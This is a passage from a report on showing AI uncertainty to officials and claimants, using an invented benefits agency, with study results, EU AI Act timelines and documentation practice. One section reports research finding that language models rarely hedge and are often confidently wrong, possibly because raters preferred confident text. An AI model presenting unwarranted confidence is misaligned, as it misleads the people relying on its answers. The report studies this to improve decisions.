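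For common kinds of claim, the official can treat a score of 30% as a frequency if 30% of the agency's own claims with that score turn out to be overpaid, whatever the modeller had in mind. With only four past cases, nobody can check this calibration, and the official is relying on somebody's judgment. The screen should therefore show the basis for the score, such as "based on 300 past claims" or "based on an assumption, because we have only four similar claims".

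### Confidence scores and the record on similar cases

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend showing doctors how an AI system performed on earlier cases like the current one. The evidence comes from a study of 272 people, in which showing the system's record on similar cases improved decisions but stating its overall accuracy did not. Four of the article's five authors had run that study.

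In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked members of the American public to judge from census details whether a person earned more than $80,000. Participants practised on 10 people, then judged 40 for a bonus, and were told the right answer each time. The AI judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
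| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and the difference was less than two answers in 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Confidence scores helped at least as much as the record on similar cases, but Gurney and colleagues don't mention this in their abstract.

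When people were told the AI's overall accuracy, their odds of following it rose by about 31%, but their answers were hardly any better.

In the published figures, people who saw the AI's record were more likely to follow its confident but wrong predictions than people who saw only the prediction, although Gurney and colleagues write that the record was especially valuable in such cases. Behzad and colleagues had arranged for four of the AI's eight mistakes to come with high confidence and a good record on similar people. On those four, the odds of following the wrong prediction were about 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence score as for people who saw only the prediction, and about 1.9 times as high for people who saw the record. The record may have misled people less than the confidence score, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

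On the other four mistakes, confidence and the record were both low, and the odds of following the AI fell by about 39% and 45%. People evidently used the figures and did worse when the figures were wrong. An agency should therefore test its estimates before displaying them.

"Similar" also needs a definition. Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to group people by where the AI tended to fail, but the tree predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy. An agency could instead group claims by whether the earnings record is complete. That rule would be cruder, but every official could understand it.

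Other studies of displayed probabilities have found small benefits or none. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), showing people the AI's prediction greatly improved their accuracy, and also showing its uncertainty improved their accuracy slightly more (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual puzzles. AI support raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but there was no statistical evidence that adding probabilities or explanations helped more than the prediction alone.

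The puzzle study suggests that two displays with similar average results can lead to different mistakes. People who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. If those rates held elsewhere, people would get more answers right with probabilities when the AI was right less than about 72% of the time, and with written explanations when it was right more often. The study reports these rates only as descriptions, so the 72% threshold is a rough guide, but it suggests using probabilities for the agency's flags, which are right 44% of the time.

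### Saying where the system fails

Telling people about a specific weakness in an AI can prevent mistakes that its advice would otherwise cause. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes a bird-identification task in which the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart without the AI, and also with it when the researchers told them about this fault. Those who saw only the AI's prediction trusted it and did significantly worse.

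The effect on overall accuracy was less consistent. In a task with satellite images, the descriptions made no difference. Where accuracy improved, it was mainly because people relied more on the AI for cases outside the described weaknesses. A warning about one kind of claim may therefore increase officials' trust in the model's advice on all the others, which is desirable only if the list of weaknesses is reasonably complete.

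### Trials of prediction sets

Prediction sets have done better in trials than the yes-or-no example might suggest, because most trials involved many possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

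People who saw the conformal sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. They also chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated coverage justified. But they weren't consistently faster, and the model's first choice alone was more accurate than the people using its output on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where it was right 67.2% of the time.

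The length of a set affects how accurately people answer. In a follow-up on the emotion task, less efficient sets, which averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, reduced people's accuracy to 56.9%. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested much longer sets. They asked 600 people to label images from a choice of 1,000 labels, and distorted many of the images with effects such as blur or snow.

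On easy distorted images, people who saw the model's single best answer with its probability were right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw prediction sets. On hard distorted images, the single answer often misled people:

| What participants saw | Images with shorter sets (average 30 labels) | Images with longer sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
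| Best answer with probability | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten best answers with probabilities | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

When the sets averaged 91 labels, people did about as well without help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding the predictions may be better in such cases. A benefits agency could likewise withhold its model's output when it is too vague to narrow an official's search.

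Prediction sets can also help more with some groups of cases than with others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a later trial in which 600 people classified photographs, short biographies or voice recordings. One version of the sets had 90% coverage on average, and another had roughly equal coverage for each group of people shown or described. The table compares the groups that benefited most and least. A figure of 1.00 would mean the sets improved the odds of a right answer equally for both.

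| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage widened the gap in all three tasks. When the model is less accurate for a group, that group's sets have to be longer to reach the same coverage, and longer sets help people less. Some results for single groups could be due to chance, but the pattern was consistent.

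This complicates the earlier advice to calibrate sets separately for each group. If claims with irregular earnings are harder for the model, equal coverage will produce "either" more often for those claims, and officials will get less help with them. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long instead, but then the sets would omit the right answer more often for the harder group. The agency should compare what officials decide for each group under both versions. Showing probabilities instead would avoid that choice, but the agency would still have to calibrate them for each group.

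### Verbal hedges and confident prose

Chatbot users usually see only the chatbot's words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities. The 301 participants read the model's explanation of each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all now old.

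People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities would rank the right one higher about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations ranked the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

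Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

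However, their own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the facts, such as an official who can phone the employer.

Language models have often failed to give such warnings. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, 47% of the confident answers were wrong on average. People relied heavily on answers whether or not the model had marked them as certain. This is compatible with the effect of "I am not sure" in the other study, because an answer with no marker may sound confident.

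Zhou and colleagues also found that human raters preferred text without expressions of uncertainty. Developers use such ratings to train models, which may have taught the models not to hedge. Newer models may hedge more, so an agency should check whether its own model does.

Readers also judge a system's confidence by how it behaves. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, in which people thought a person or an AI system was more confident when it answered quickly or the question seemed easy, even when this was unjustified. A chatbot that answers a difficult question about benefits in one second may therefore seem more confident than its wording suggests.

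### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

Seeing an AI's answer can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong.

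In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
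|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having money at stake made people with the AI more accurate, and they asked it less often where doing so was optional. In two of the three experiments, the money also made them decline to answer more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, average confidence when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it, although people with the AI gave far fewer right answers.

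Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants had no obvious way to know that, and someone whose own AI assistant is usually right about films might reasonably expect the same here. The experiments show how much wrong advice can harm people who have no warning, but not how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right. They also didn't test whether a statement of uncertainty would help.

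The risk for the benefits agency is greatest when "I don't know" is the correct finding. An investigator who can't establish whether a claim was overpaid should record that, but a fluent recommendation from a language model may lead her to write "overpaid" instead. That would harm the claimant and add a wrong label to the files.

Conflicting advice doesn't always make people more confident. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them. They then saw an estimate, labelled as AI, that the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction. Confidence fell afterwards, especially among people who rejected the advice. The result may differ from that of the film experiments because these participants had already committed to an answer, while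 many in the film experiments probably had none. Because every participant received advice, the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to it.

### Whether people distrust or ignore stated uncertainty

In the income study, people who saw the AI's confidence had about 35% higher odds of following its predictions than those who saw only the predictions. Some designers worry about the opposite effect, that people who see an uncertain output will stop using the system. Trust did fall in cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, which was the purpose of showing the confidence.

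The opposite worry is that people ignore the information. They clearly noticed it in the income study, the trials of prediction sets and the experiment with hedged explanations. But noticing it often made little difference to the final decision, as in the puzzle study and the admissions experiment described earlier, where officers decided much the same whichever score they saw. A better display would solve the problem when people ignore a figure because it is badly presented, but not when they ignore it because they have no way to act on it.

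Providers also have a commercial reason to leave uncertainty out if customers prefer confident text, as Zhou and colleagues' raters did. A deployer can't assume that a provider has chosen the wording that leads to the best decisions, but it can ask for the test results or run its own test.

### Designing for officials and for claimants

An official can look things up, so her screen should help her decide what to check. For the example claim, it might show: "30% chance that an investigator would find an overpayment. 90 of 300 flags on claims with incomplete earnings records were right. The March payslip is missing." She can compare the probability with the threshold, see from the 300 past flags how much evidence there is, and try to get the missing payslip. The overall accuracy of 94% can go in the manual.

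Almost all the experiments used members of the public, often on tasks where they knew less than the model, so an agency should test the screen on its own staff. It could take 40 closed claims with reliable answers, 32 of which the model got right, and give them to two groups of officials with different screens. The eight claims the model got wrong should include some high-confidence mistakes, because a display of confidence is most likely to mislead people there. Suppose the first group correctly decides 30 of the 32 claims the model got right and 2 of the 8 it got wrong, while the second group correctly decides 27 and 5. Both groups make 32 correct decisions, but the second screen is better for catching the model's mistakes. The agency's choice should depend on whether those mistakes would have led to needless investigations or missed overpayments.

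The model's probability is less useful to a claimant, who needs to know what is missing and what she can do about it: "We don't have your March payslip. Most claims with a missing payslip turn out to be correct. Please send it by 14 May." If she asks the agency's chatbot the kind of question that tests show it often gets wrong, a short answer with "I am not sure" and an official's phone number is better than three fluent paragraphs. The chatbot should hedge only on such questions, since a warning on every answer would not help her decide which ones to check.

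## Recording the uncertainties and disclosing them

The figures on an official's screen come from tests that somebody ran months or years earlier. If nobody recorded who ran those tests, on which version of the model and with what result, no successor, claimant's lawyer or regulator can tell which figures still hold.

### One entry for each uncertainty

A usable entry gives the source of the uncertainty, the evidence for it, and its size or the reason no size is given. It also records who bears the harm, what the agency has done about the uncertainty, who is responsible and what event should trigger a new check. The table gives these details for the invented benefits agency, using results calculated earlier.

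| Source | Evidence | Size | Who bears the harm | Measure taken | Responsible | New check when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Audit of 1,000 random old claims from each of two groups | Files show overpayment rates of 4% and 2%; the audit found about 5% in both (3.6% to 6.4%) | People with correct claims in the first group, which gets twice as many checks | Correct the rates before retraining | Head of data | Anyone retrains the model |
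| Opacity | The supplier can't say why a claim gets its score; staff tested a ten-line points list on the same claims | No figure for the hidden reasons; the list would add 10 needless investigations and 10 missed overpayments a year | Claimants who can't contest a flag | Replace the model with the list | Director of benefits | The supplier offers a new version |
| Inputs at the time of use | Results of 800 flags | 52% right on complete earnings records, 30% on incomplete ones | 210 people a year with correct claims but incomplete records | Ask for the payslip before investigating | Head of claims | The online form changes |
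| Conditions of use | Finished investigations each month; a random sample of 500 claims | 44% of flags right now; 23% if overpayments fell from 5% of claims to 2% | People with correct claims whom the model flags after the change | Pause the model if the rate falls below 35% | Head of investigations | Earnings rules change, or flags stay below 55 a month for two months |
| The model's frame | A welfare adviser's reports of underpaid clients | None, because nobody has counted underpayments | Underpaid claimants | Count them in the next random sample | Official who commissioned the model | The sample is finished |

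The sizes of two uncertainties are missing or incomplete, and their entries explain why. If a cell were left blank, a reader could not tell whether the uncertainty was small or nobody had assessed it.

The trigger for a review has to be something a person will notice. A review triggered by "any change to the checks before suspension" would have caught HMRC's dropped payroll check in time, but an annual review might not have.

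The responsibility column is included because the Council of Europe warns that when many specialists contribute to an algorithm, each may assume somebody else will deal with the ethical problems. In a real record, this column should contain a name and a date, and the person named needs the power to pause the system.

One source of uncertainty can need several entries. The disagreement among the agency's ten equally good models also comes partly from the training data, but correcting the labels might not reduce it, so it needs its own measure and trigger.

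### What the EU's AI Act requires

If the invented agency were in the European Union, its model would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which Frohnapfel and colleagues say include access to essential public services. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, adds that this includes the labels (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must also identify gaps in the data and examine it for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*. The agency creates this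 kind of feedback loop when it investigates flagged claims and then retrains on the results.

Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The provider has to specify some other items, such as the input data and performance on specific persons or groups, only "when appropriate".

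Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The power to override is easy to grant but may change nothing. An official who has it could still follow 45 of 50 deliberately wrong recommendations, so the record should include test results showing how often officials follow such recommendations.

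Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article sets no minimum, and neither it nor Article 13 expressly mentions calibration or a margin of error. A provider could declare the agency's model 94% accurate and leave out that a model that flagged nobody would score higher. *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but recitals are not legally binding. Article 13's general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output is a stronger argument against declaring the accuracy figure alone.

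The articles therefore cover most of the columns in the agency's record, at least for data, inputs and conditions. They are weakest on the model's frame, because a provider can describe the purpose as "finding overpayments" and meet every requirement for that purpose while underpaid claimants go unnoticed.

### When the rules apply

None of these four articles applies to a benefits system yet, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

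| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which on its face includes Article 86 on explanations |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 for Annex III uses, such as public benefits and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

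The last row matters most to an agency that already has a model. If the model is in use before December 2027, the agency and its provider have until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules, unless the model's design changes significantly after December 2027. This spares them from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to put off redesigning a faulty model.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them, and a provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. Frohnapfel and colleagues report that publication was planned for 2025. The standards had still not appeared in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The new dates don't depend on the standards, and Legal 500's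 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

Providers can already use ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification for assessing classification models published in 2022, though a newer version will replace it. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after release by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin.

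One part of the Omnibus is already useful. Providers could previously use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in high-risk systems under strict conditions, and a new Article 4a extends this to deployers. An agency that knew as little about its claimants as DWP does could use the article to test for bias by more than age, if no other data would do. But the article does not require deployers to look for bias.

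### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

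It is unclear whether she can use this right today, and a court may have to decide. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, should have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and an agency could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until those rules apply. It could also argue that the Act does not cover older systems until somebody redesigns them or until 2030. The claimant could answer that the legislators chose which chapters to delay and did not include Chapter IX.

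The scope is also narrower than it looks. A suspension of payments would probably qualify as a significant effect, an investigation might, and a letter asking for a payslip probably wouldn't. At least on a literal reading, the explanation need not include the reason for the model's score. An agency might write only that a model selected the claim and an official then found undeclared earnings.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more than that, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from Austria's Sozialministerium, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. AlgoSoc doubts that Article 86 will add much in practice, because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right and the article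 covers only high-risk systems.

### The American framework

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST recommends that organisations report performance together with its uncertainty, document how far results apply outside the conditions in which they developed the system, and record the risks they can't or won't measure.

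On these points, NIST's framework is closer to the agency's record than the AI Act is. The last recommendation calls for entries such as "None, because nobody has counted underpayments". But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can say it "uses" the framework after adopting very little of it.

NIST added a companion document on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. A year later, the US government's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes wouldn't directly affect the advice on measurement, but a supplier that cites the framework should still say which version it followed.

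### Model cards and dataset documentation

Developers already have templates for some of this. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), proposes the model card, a short document that states what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups and under different conditions, and where people shouldn't use it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes a similar document for datasets, with questions about who collected the data, how they labelled it and what is missing.

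Developers tend to fill in the easy parts of documentation. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers most often completed the section on training and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found that 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

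Many of the developers on Hugging Face are volunteers or researchers, so a company selling to a government may well document its models better. It is still plausible that suppliers describe training more fully than limitations, because describing training takes little time, while describing limitations requires running tests. Even a complete model card may not be informative, because counting completed sections doesn't show whether their contents are true.

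A buyer can start the agency's record from a model card, which will usually help with the first four columns if the provider has filled it in properly. The buyer has to name the person responsible and set the trigger for a new check.

### Who needs which part

A regulator needs nearly everything, including the failed tests, the test files and the reasons for the threshold. Without the failed tests, it can't tell a reliable system from one whose provider ran twenty tests and reported only one. Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess compliance. The Omnibus clarified that equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents by applying to the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

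A deployer that buys its model needs to know whether the provider's tests apply to its own cases. The benefits agency needs to know the rate of correct flags on complete and incomplete records, which earnings rules were in force when the provider ran the tests, and which groups the provider couldn't test. It doesn't need the model's millions of internal numbers, though it should know who has inspected them.

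The claimant needs much less information, but she needs it sooner. She should learn that a model selected her claim, what information was missing or doubtful, what the official decided and how to object. How well the agency can explain her score depends on the opacity entry. If it keeps its opaque model, it can't honestly name the reason for the score. If it uses the points list instead, it could tell her in the letter that the missing payslip added 20 points.

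### Objections to fuller disclosure

Suppliers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This is a fair reason not to publish a model's code, and the Council of Europe says that transparent code isn't enough to ensure ethical behaviour anyway. It suggests audits, which leave a record of how the system reached its decisions. Auditors can work under a duty of confidence. The objection is much weaker for error rates, since a competitor can't rebuild a model from knowing that 44% of its flags are right.

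DWP justifies its secrecy by the risk of gaming, which is a more serious worry for a benefits agency. The agency can keep the points list private and still publish the error rates, the audit results and the names of those responsible, none of which would help a fraudster much. Honest claimants need to know when a payslip is missing, and telling a claimant this reveals only what she could have guessed.

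The agency can also use a random sample to check whether people are gaming the model. A sample of 500 claims should contain about eight overpayments that the model failed to flag. If people learned to avoid being flagged and missed overpayments doubled, the sample would contain about 15, which staff would probably notice. The sample would be better at detecting gaming than deterring it, because each claimant has only a 5% chance of being included.

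Some critics think the paperwork is already excessive. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly gave more time without fixing this. Readers can also trust a long document more than it deserves, as they did the longer explanations in the experiments described earlier. Article 13 requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", which is hard to achieve in one document. Separate documents for the regulator, the deployer and the claimant would help, provided they all draw on the same record so that they can't contradict each other.

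The hardest objection to answer is that a provider that looks for faults creates evidence against itself, while one that never looks has nothing to disclose. The AI Act partly addresses this, because Article 13 covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones. A provider of a benefits model could hardly claim that a change in earnings rules was unforeseeable, but it could more easily claim not to have foreseen that investigators had overlooked overpayments in one group. A buyer can partly reduce this problem by requiring the audit of old claims in the contract and paying for it whatever it finds.
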